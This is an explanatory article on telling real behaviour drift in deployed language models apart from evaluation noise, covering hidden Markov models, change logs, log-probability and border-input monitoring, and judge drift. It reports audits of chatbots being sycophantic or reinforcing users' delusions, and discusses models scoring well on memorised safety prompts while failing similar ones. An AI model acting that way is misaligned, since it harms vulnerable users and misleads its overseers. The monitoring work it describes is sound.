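# Separating behaviour drift from evaluation noise in deployed AI models with hidden Markov models

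## Why two runs of the same safety evaluation disagree

In a safety evaluation, testers send a language model a fixed set of prompts and score its answers, for example on whether it refused a harmful request, or whether it calmed a distressed user or egged them on. Developers and outside auditors repeat these tests on models already in public use, because a model can change after release. The scores vary from one run to the next. Some of that variation is drift, a real change over time in how the served model behaves, which can be sudden or gradual. The rest is evaluation noise, which would appear even if the served model had not changed. A hidden Markov model is a statistical tool for separating the two, and has long been used in speech recognition, finance and DNA analysis. It treats the language model's true behaviour as a state that nobody observes directly, and the result of each test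 run (a reading) as a noisy measurement of that state.

### A reversal in two months

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of two readings that disagree. The study tested how OpenAI's chatbots treat a user who is sliding into delusion or conspiracy thinking. One of the chatbots was tested through gpt-5-chat-latest, an endpoint, which is a named service that programs use to query a model. The provider can change what runs behind that name. In August 2025, the endpoint showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, that ratio was roughly reversed.

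In the test, a second language model, Kimi K2, plays the user, with instructions to be trusting and easily led. It opens with one of fourteen prompts, and the conversation runs for twenty turns. In one prompt, the user thinks the elevators and hallway lights are responding to their mood. Graders mark every reply for four positive behaviours (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to outside help) and four negative ones (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice). Each instance gets a strength from 1 to 3, and the score is the strength-weighted count per turn, averaged over conversations.

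The two runs used the same endpoint name but differed in other ways. The August figures come from *Spiral-Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Sam Paech, who later joined the Princeton-led audit as a co-author. The October figures come from the audit team's own runs. Kirgis and colleagues kept only the fourteen of the benchmark's thirty prompts that they had used themselves, so the prompts match. In both runs, Kimi K2 played the user and GPT-5 was the judge that scored the answers. The grading procedure differed, however. Paech splits a finished conversation into chunks and has the judge look for nine behaviours, while the audit team graded turn by turn and looked for eight, leaving out claims of consciousness.

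That difference probably didn't produce the reversal. The older ChatGPT-4o went through the same two procedures and scored roughly the same in August and October, and a change in grading would be unlikely to reverse one model's result without affecting the other's. Chance is also a poor explanation for a gap this wide, even with only fourteen conversations on each side. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The two human graders' averages for the October conversations were 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of about 2.6.

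The name "GPT-5" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI offered more than one model under it. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, a news report on the original results, put "GPT-5" at the top of the table with a safety score of 87 out of 100. That score seems inconsistent with a ten-to-one excess of bad behaviour, so the high scorer was probably the separate endpoint for developers, not the chat one.

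OpenAI's own records suggest real drift. Its *Model Release Notes* for October 3, 2025 announce an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, meant to improve its responses to people in distress. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3 versions on deliberately difficult prompts. The share of answers that stayed within policy rose sharply in the areas the audit was testing, from 27.3% to 92.6% where the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% where the user was becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. On prompts about extremism, it barely changed, going from 93.3% to 92.5%.

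The project page for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes the change as silent, which is only partly right. The endpoint's name gave no sign of it, but OpenAI had announced an update, which the paper's timeline of ChatGPT's year omits. The release note gives a rollout date for ChatGPT users but not for the endpoint, so the link to the October tests is likely but not certain. Rerunning the test can no longer settle the matter. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists gpt-5-chat-latest for shutdown on July 23, 2026, and OpenAI has scheduled the GPT-5 version that served as judge for shutdown on December 11, 2026.

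### What can move a score

A score can move because of a change in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's message), or the serving software and its settings. Such a change alters what users get, so it is drift. Random sampling, the test items and the judge can also move a score while the served model stays the same, and that movement is noise.

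The October 2025 update is an example of new training, and a model often keeps the same name after such updates. In the GPT-5.3 Instant system card, OpenAI (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may differ slightly from those in earlier cards because it tests the latest version of each model.

Behaviour also commonly drifts without any change in weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a caching change with a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to be brief, which lowered the score on one of the evaluations it ran afterwards by 3%. Each change affected a different part of the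 traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

None of the three affected Anthropic's API, the interface that programs use. A tester who ran a weekly suite through the API would have correctly found no change there, but would have been wrong to conclude that the product hadn't changed. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar difference at OpenAI, where ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat window. An evaluation run through one interface can therefore miss drift in another.

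Sampling is the most common source of noise. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. To measure this variation, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sends two models the same prompts twenty or thirty times each, with the randomness setting at zero and at 0.7. Although the title uses the word "drift", this kind of variation is noise by the definitions above. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a piece of database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests silent infrastructure changes as the cause. That may be right, but an unchanged model that occasionally writes the unsafe version could also produce one pass followed by one fail.

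A tester can run a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should show no difference beyond noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that its null test came out at zero and that most of the noise was from the model's own variability, not from the AI judge. The size of each source of noise will differ between suites.

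In an early dispute about drift, the apparent size of the change depended heavily on which numbers were in the test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, they gave GPT-4 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that this showed a change in behaviour but not in ability. When Chen and colleagues later tested a mix of 500 primes and 500 composites, the fall was smaller, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Both sides accepted that there was drift but disagreed about what it meant.

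Judges also disagree with each other. In the delusion audit, the two human graders' turn-by-turn scores for positive and negative behaviour correlated at only 0.52. Each grader's scores correlated more strongly with GPT-5's, at 0.65 and 0.67.

Noise in this sense can include lasting shifts as well as random variation around a stable average. If a tester switches to a stricter judge in June, every reading from then on shifts, which looks exactly like drift on a chart. Statistical analysis of the scores alone can't separate the two. Changes in which model variant answers can also be noise. If a provider splits requests between two variants, random variation in which one answers is noise as long as the split stays constant, but a change in the split is drift.

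### The hidden Markov model

McClintock, Langrock and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models*, wrote for ecologists, who face a similar problem: an animal is hungry or sated, and the observer sees only whether it is feeding. They define the model through two sequences. The hidden states $S_1, \dots, S_T$ run over the time points $1$ to $T$, and each state takes one of $N$ possible values. The readings $X_1, \dots, X_T$ are what the observer records. Three ingredients specify the rest:

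- The initial distribution $\delta$ gives the probability of each state at the first time point.
- The transition matrix $\Gamma$ has $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Its entry $\gamma_{ij} = \Pr(S_{t+1} = j \mid S_t = i)$ is a transition probability, the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ between one time point and the next. Each row adds up to 1.
- The emission distribution $f(x \mid S_t = i)$ gives the probability of each possible reading $x$ when the system is in state $i$.

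For a language model with two conditions, good and bad, the transition matrix $\Gamma$ has four entries, the probabilities of staying good, turning bad, staying bad and recovering. The method is attractive because it describes drift with this matrix and noise separately, with the emission distribution.

Two assumptions hold it together. The first is the Markov property: the chance of each state next week depends only on the state this week, and not on how long the model has been there or what came before. The second is conditional independence: given this week's state, this week's reading has no further connection with any other reading or state. As a diagram, the model is two rows of circles. The upper row holds the states in order, with an arrow from each one to the next. A single arrow drops from each state to the reading beneath it. No arrow joins one reading to another. Written as a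 formula, the probability of a full history of states and readings is a product with one factor for each arrow, plus one for the starting state:

$$\Pr(S_{1:T}, X_{1:T}) = \delta_{S_1}\, f(X_1 \mid S_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} \gamma_{S_{t-1} S_t}\, f(X_t \mid S_t)$$

Both assumptions can fail for a deployed model. If a provider ships an update every six weeks, the time since the last change helps to predict the next one, which violates the Markov property. Replacing the judge halfway through violates conditional independence, because all later readings then share an error unrelated to the state. A hidden Markov model also has a finite number of states, so it has to represent slow, continuous drift as a few steps.

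### A year of false changes

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester sends the same 200 harmful-request prompts to one endpoint every week and counts the failures, meaning answers that comply when they should refuse. The endpoint has two hidden states, with a true failure rate of 4% in state A and 8% in state B. If each prompt fails independently and with the same probability within a state, the emission distributions are binomial, with an average of 8 failures in state A and 16 in state B.

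The obvious way to read such a series is to draw a line in the middle and call a week "bad" if it has 12 or more failures. Now let the model stay in state A for the entire year. The chance that a given week is labelled bad anyway is

$$p = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{11} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.04^k\, 0.96^{200-k} = 0.1075$$

or a little more than one week in ten. Two neighbouring weeks carry different labels with probability $2p(1-p) = 0.192$. A year of 52 readings has 51 neighbouring pairs, so the tester should expect 9.8 changes of status in a year in which nothing changed. A typical year has five or six bad weeks, mostly isolated, and each isolated one counts twice, once as a decline and once as a recovery. The chance of a whole year without a single bad week is about 1 in 370.

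A higher line gives fewer false changes, at a price.

| A week is "bad" at | Chance of the label in state A | False changes per year in state A | Weeks in state B labelled "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more failures | 10.7% | 9.8 | 11.7% |
| 14 or more failures | 3.1% | 3.1 | 26.4% |
| 16 or more failures | 0.7% | 0.7 | 46.3% |

With the line at 16, false changes nearly vanish, but almost half the weeks with a doubled failure rate pass as good. Real suites will not match these figures exactly, because prompts differ in difficulty and some fail together, which can make the spread of readings narrower or wider than in a binomial distribution.

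A fixed line ignores how far a reading falls from it and what happened in the weeks on either side. Twelve failures are only 1.37 times as probable in state B as in state A, which is very weak evidence for B, while sixteen are 26 times as probable. A hidden Markov model combines these ratios with the transition probabilities. Suppose the chance of switching state in either direction is 2% a week (also invented) and the tester is sure that last week's state was A. A reading of 12 then raises the probability of state B from 2% to only 2.7%. A reading of 16 would raise it to 35%, and a second 16 the week after would raise it to 93%. These calculations assume that the failure rates and the switching rate are known. A real tester has to estimate them from the same noisy readings, often with gaps between tests, or with tests that someone ran because they already suspected a problem.

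## Recording when the served model changed

A dated record of when the served model changed provides evidence of drift beyond test scores. A tester can compile it from providers' update announcements, version name changes and fault reports, and from outside monitoring of the endpoint for unannounced changes. Ideally, someone who has not seen the scores compiles the record before anyone fits a hidden Markov model. Someone who knows that the scores dipped in March will search harder for a cause in March, so the record will no longer be an independent check on the fitted model.

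Rollouts can take days and faults can start small and grow, so each entry should give the earliest and latest times the change could have happened. It should also name the source and the interface affected (the API, the chat window or a coding tool). For every test run, the tester should save the model name requested, the name the API returned, the hosting company and the settings.

### Version names and release notes

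A provider can point an alias such as gpt-5 at a new version at any time, whereas a snapshot identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is supposed to stay with one version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine developers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose about changes after release. All nine developers offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a long series of readings under that name would combine results from several models.

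The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's model names, for example, have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, yet they refer to fixed snapshots. Even a fixed snapshot can behave differently over time, because the provider can change the system prompt, the safety filters or the serving software. The provider also reports the name that its API returns, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check it at any of the nine developers. So although a new snapshot name is good evidence of a change, an unchanged name is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

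A tester who switches hosting companies halfway through a series also changes the served system. Together AI serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at a stated numerical precision, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. Lower precision saves memory by rounding the weights, and can alter the answers. Azure by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Replicate provides the strongest identification in the sample, a content hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the deployed files. Any change to the files changes the hash, though the user still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

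Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, which cover launches and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. Only two flag changes relevant to safety. Of the seven with a consumer chatbot, none discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral lists chatbot updates in its notes for developers. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so a count could be off by one or so. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four out of nine, for developers that publish notes on behaviour changes in specific versions. A dated release note is still good evidence that something changed around that date, but a missing note is little evidence that nothing did.

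Asking the model what changed is no substitute for recording changes. The LessWrong post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to a served model. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" directive that was absent from the logged system prompt, while none did on the other. The caller cannot tell whether the model invented the directive or a hidden serving layer added it.

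### Linking published evaluations to the served model

A tester who might want to add providers' published safety scores to the series needs to know which served version each score describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examined the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies to determine whether an outsider could trace a published evaluation to the system that users reach, a link the paper calls the chain of custody. None of the thirteen met the full criterion. Their documentation did not consistently identify the version tested, show through the API which version was answering, or explain when a change in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation.

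The paper also reports four small probes of deployed systems. DeepSeek V3 behaved differently across endpoints, and one deployment behaved differently across languages. Repeating deterministic queries over 30 days showed that behaviour can also vary over time. The paper does not attribute these differences to particular causes, because no public information links the deployed systems to a specific evaluated model.

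Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result in their sample. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but not the dated snapshot that produced them. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed snapshot it evaluated, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. Both audits give a tester good reason to leave published scores out of the series, although they measured documentation and don't show that the served models differed from the tested ones.

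### A fault that the provider's tests missed

When a provider does report a fault, the report can arrive late and need correcting. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The table combines dates from Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and InfoQ's news report on the company's later postmortem, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

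| Dates in 2025 | Fault | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 to September 4, worse from August 29 | Routing error that depended on the context window (the amount of text a model can take in) | Sonnet 4 |
| August 25 to 28 (Opus), August 25 to September 2 (Sonnet) | Misconfigured servers that corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| August 26 to September 5 in the log, almost two weeks in the news report | Compiler bug affecting how the model picks its next token | Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3 |

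Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about a month after the first bug began. In its log on September 9, it described two bugs and said it was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. On September 12, it added that the second bug, apparently the compiler bug, had also affected Opus 3. In its postmortem on September 17, it described three bugs. A tester who copied the log on September 9 would have recorded too few bugs and an incomplete list of affected models, so each entry in a change record should also include the date the tester learned of the change.

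Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes the postmortem as saying that Anthropic's own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The small share of requests involved is another likely reason. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Take the invented weekly suite of 200 prompts, and suppose that a fault of this size doubles the failure rate from 4% to 8% on the affected requests only. The overall failure rate rises to

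$$0.84 \times 4\% + 0.16 \times 8\% = 4.64\%$$

The expected number of failures rises from 8 to 9.3, while chance alone typically moves the count by nearly 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need roughly 16,000 independent prompts before the fault and 16,000 during it. An ordinary score during an incident is therefore not a reason to remove the incident from the record.

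After the 2025 bugs, InfoQ reported, Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places. In the coding-tool episode of spring 2026, Anthropic tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks and saw no regression. It found the drop in quality only when it ran a broader set of evaluations after the complaints. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. The company reversed the three changes on April 7, April 10 and April 20, so a complete record of the episode has six dates, one for each change and one for each reversal. The reversals matter for a hidden Markov model because each could be a move back towards an earlier state.

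Status page headings also need careful reading. Anthropic's November 27 entry, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), reports an elevated rate of request errors and mentions no decline in answer quality. An incident like this can explain a missing reading, but it can explain a worse safety score only if the tester's software counts error messages as answers.

### Log probability tracking

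Outside monitoring can find model changes that the provider has not announced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that costs much less than the most direct approach, rerunning a benchmark every hour. Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them. The method tracks these values because almost any change to the model's weights shifts them slightly, even when the visible answer stays the same.

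The numbers also vary slightly when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token of output, and save the log probabilities. Repeat this $N$ times in each of two periods.
2. List every token that appears in either sample. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
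3. Average the log probability of each token $i$ within each period, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Pool the $2N$ responses, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and recompute $S$. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

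The last step is a permutation test. If the model did not change, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an $S$ as large as the one observed. If shuffling almost never gives an $S$ that large, the two periods probably differ.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by training it further on 1 to 512 examples, setting some of its weights to zero, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and compared log probability tracking with a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with a statistical comparison of longer text answers (Model Equality Testing). Each method's accuracy score is the chance that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing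 and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap substantially, so it is uncertain whether log probability tracking is more accurate overall than the quiz, but it certainly costs less. It was also much better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the quiz required the removal of one in sixteen and Model Equality Testing required half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes to the weights.

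### What the 37 suspected changes mean

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They tracked the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

Each hour, they computed $S$ between two neighbouring windows of 24 responses, in effect comparing one day with the next. They flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Testing at the ordinary 5% significance level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms across the roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons in 42.8 endpoint-years, even if no endpoint had ever changed.

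This threshold keeps false alarms down, but it probably misses many of the small changes that the method caught on TinyChange. The method is also poor at finding gradual drift because it compares neighbouring days, and a change spread over several months may never produce a large difference between one day and the next.

Nobody confirmed the details of any suspected change. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

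The method responds to new hardware or serving software as well as to new training, so the figure of 0.86 a year is not a rate of safety-relevant change. On the provider Chutes, for example, the tokens once changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the system converts numbers to text. Conversely, a provider could change how a model handles harmful requests, for example with a separate filter, without affecting the first token after "x". Even if a model passed its safety tests before a flagged change, a tester can't assume the change is harmless. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, in theory and in experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update.

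The figure also does not represent providers in general. The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, did so. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Rates also varied widely. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the average rate, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 400. A modeller could use 0.86 changes a year, or about 1.7% a week, as an initial guess for a transition probability, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

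### Monitoring without log probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts, called border inputs in the paper, for which two tokens are practically tied for the highest score. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model should always choose its highest-scoring token. But when two tokens are this close, rounding and variation in server load can affect which one scores higher, so the same prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which one token appears every time.

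The paper's theory explains why these prompts are useful. When two or more tokens are tied for most likely, the signal from a small change in the weights, relative to sampling noise, grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, for almost any direction of change. When one token is clearly ahead, the signal relative to noise falls to zero.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends a large number of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times to establish a reference. At each later check, it sends five of the prompts three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference. One prompt would be too noisy, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed.

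On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 with hourly monitoring for $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that needed only text reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The researchers found at least one border input for between 73% and 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes: on January 29, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. None of the 37 earlier detections was corroborated as well as this one. Eight changes across 53 endpoints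 in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. But the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, and eight is a small number, so the higher rate isn't evidence that providers have begun changing their models more often.

Another option is to compare the style of longer texts. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write fictional reviews and news stories, then compared features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. This could tell apart several older OpenAI models, but because those are separate models, the result is only weak evidence that the method would detect a minor update to one of them.

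Providers can make all such monitoring harder. A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token requests there, but not on OpenAI's own API. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers they scored either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in language that could cover it.

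Testers should record a monitoring alert as a suspected change, with the range of dates when the change could have happened, until a release note or incident report supports it. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using alerts to trigger fuller investigations. A tester who runs the safety suite after an alert should label that run as extra and still keep to the weekly schedule. Otherwise, the series will over-represent periods when someone already suspected a change.

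## Keeping the test and the judge constant

Besides a record of changes to the served model, a tester needs the prompts, settings and scoring to stay the same from one date to the next. This is difficult because prompts can end up in training data, and the judge is usually a language model behind an API, which its provider can update as easily as the model under test.

### Frozen and rotating prompts

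The suite should have a core set of prompts whose wording never changes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) asked 45 models to agree with one of two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna. On average, the models agreed about 25 percentage points more often when the question ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?". With a fixed core, a tester can rule out that this month's prompts were harder than last month's.

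A model may have trained on the prompts in a frozen core. Parikh warns that this can happen with any public test and recommends using fresh scenes alongside the frozen ones. A model that has trained on a safety suite might refuse those exact prompts but still comply with similar ones. Its failure rate on the frozen core might fall from 8% to 4%, and the tester would report an improvement that users would not see.

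A second, rotating set of prompts can reveal whether the model has been trained on the frozen prompts, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that every time window then contains different work, which makes scores harder to compare over time. If the frozen score improves and the rotating score doesn't, the model may have been trained on the frozen prompts, or the fresh prompts may have become harder. The tester can make the second explanation less likely by writing one large private pool of prompts at the start, drawing each week's set from it at random and using each prompt only once. The random draw still adds noise. With 50 fresh prompts a week and a failure rate of 8%, the tester should expect four failures a week, give or take two, so the comparison only becomes informative over several months.

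Paraphrases allow a more direct check. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each published item with a reworded version. A model that memorised the item should do better on the original wording, while a model that has the skill should do equally well on both. For a safety suite, a growing gap between the frozen prompts and their paraphrases would suggest training on the frozen wording. Contamination that leaves rankings unchanged can still distort a drift series, because the series tracks the level of one endpoint's score rather than its rank among other models.

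### Settings, repeated runs and a control model

The tester should also fix the temperature, the system prompt, the length limit, the judge's instructions and the software that reads the judge's verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. They could not say whether the debate was responsible, because their software substituted a default or kept the previous verdict when it failed to read a new one, and they had not saved the raw responses. A tester who saves every raw answer and every raw verdict can check for such failures later. Fixing the settings removes only the changes on the tester's side.

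Running the suite several times on each date reduces the effect of random sampling, and the spread between runs helps to measure the noise. Repeated runs do not reduce an error that they all share. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each. Averaging repeated grades made a judge more consistent but brought it no closer to the human grades.

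To catch errors in the testing pipeline, the tester can add a pinned control model, whose weights and settings stay the same throughout. The tester sends both models the same prompts on the same dates and has the same judge score their answers. If both get worse in the same week, the likely cause is the testing pipeline. If only the deployed model gets worse, the tester can largely rule out an edited prompt template, a software fault or a judge that has become stricter with both models.

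The tester should run the control on their own hardware rather than through a commercial API, since most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in open-weight models served that way. The control should also fail some of the time. If it refuses every harmful request, its score can't improve when the judge becomes more lenient.

A control model can't show whether the deployed model has trained on the prompts, because the control's own training has ended. It can also miss a change in the judge that affects only answers written in the deployed model's style. The control is more useful as an alarm than as a routine correction, because subtracting its score from every reading adds noise. In the invented weekly suite, chance typically moves the count of failures by 2.8 in state A. If the control has the same failure rate, chance typically moves the difference between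 the two counts by 3.9.

### How far a judge can move

Replacing the judge can shift scores by more than most real changes in a model would. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same essays, and the average grade moved in all five, by between 19 and 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, which was stricter. The direction was not predictable, since replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 had raised grades by 45 points.

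Anchor items, which are fixed answers with fixed human labels, reveal such shifts when the judge rescores them over time. Unlike a control model, they involve no new answers, so a change in their scores can come only from the judge or the software around it. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays under both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift needed about 100 essays.

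A suite that counts failures needs more anchors, because most answers are clear cases that any judge would label the same way. Suppose the judge in the invented series begins to mark an extra 4% of answers as failures, enough to make state A look like state B. If the anchors are typical answers, about eight of 200 labels would flip, all in the same direction. If flips in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. With 50 anchors, only about two labels would flip, too few to show that the judge had changed.

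The tester could get more flips by choosing borderline answers as anchors, but the anchors would then give a poor estimate of how far the real series had moved. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer judges score the same machine learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set of anchors, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the anchors instead underestimated the shift, giving 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool.

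### Telling judge drift from model drift

Sunkavalli's check works when the tester knows that there are two versions to compare. An unannounced change to the judge could come at any time, so the tester has to keep checking, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for this situation, assuming that the product's answers arrive in a continuous stream. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a main monitor raises an alarm if quality falls. If the stronger judge becomes stricter, the main monitor can raise the same alarm even though the product is unchanged.

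Li's solution is a second monitor that watches only the judge:

1. Before monitoring starts, collect a set of answers with human labels. Have the judge score them all, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
2. At regular intervals (every fifth item in the main experiments), pick one of these anchors at random and have the current judge score it again.
3. Test continuously whether the gap has moved away from its starting value.
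4. If either monitor raises an alarm, compare the timing of the two to decide what changed.

The third step uses an e-process, a running total of evidence that the tester may inspect at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. It works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has become more lenient. After $n$ anchor scores, the wealth is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\bigr)$$

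Here $g_i$ is the latest gap between judge and human, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_0$ is its average at the start. The stake $\lambda_i$ can depend only on earlier results, and a limit on its size keeps the wealth from going negative. A second gambler makes the opposite bet, that the judge has become stricter.

If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the game is fair and neither gambler can expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler's wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) derives this from the fact that no rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. For a 10% false-alarm rate, a single bet would need to reach 10. Li runs ten bets on the first dataset, two for each of five scoring criteria, and so raises an alarm only if one of them reaches 100.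 If every rescaled gap were 0.05 above its starting value and the stake stayed at 1, the wealth would grow by 5% each time and pass 100 at the 95th anchor score.

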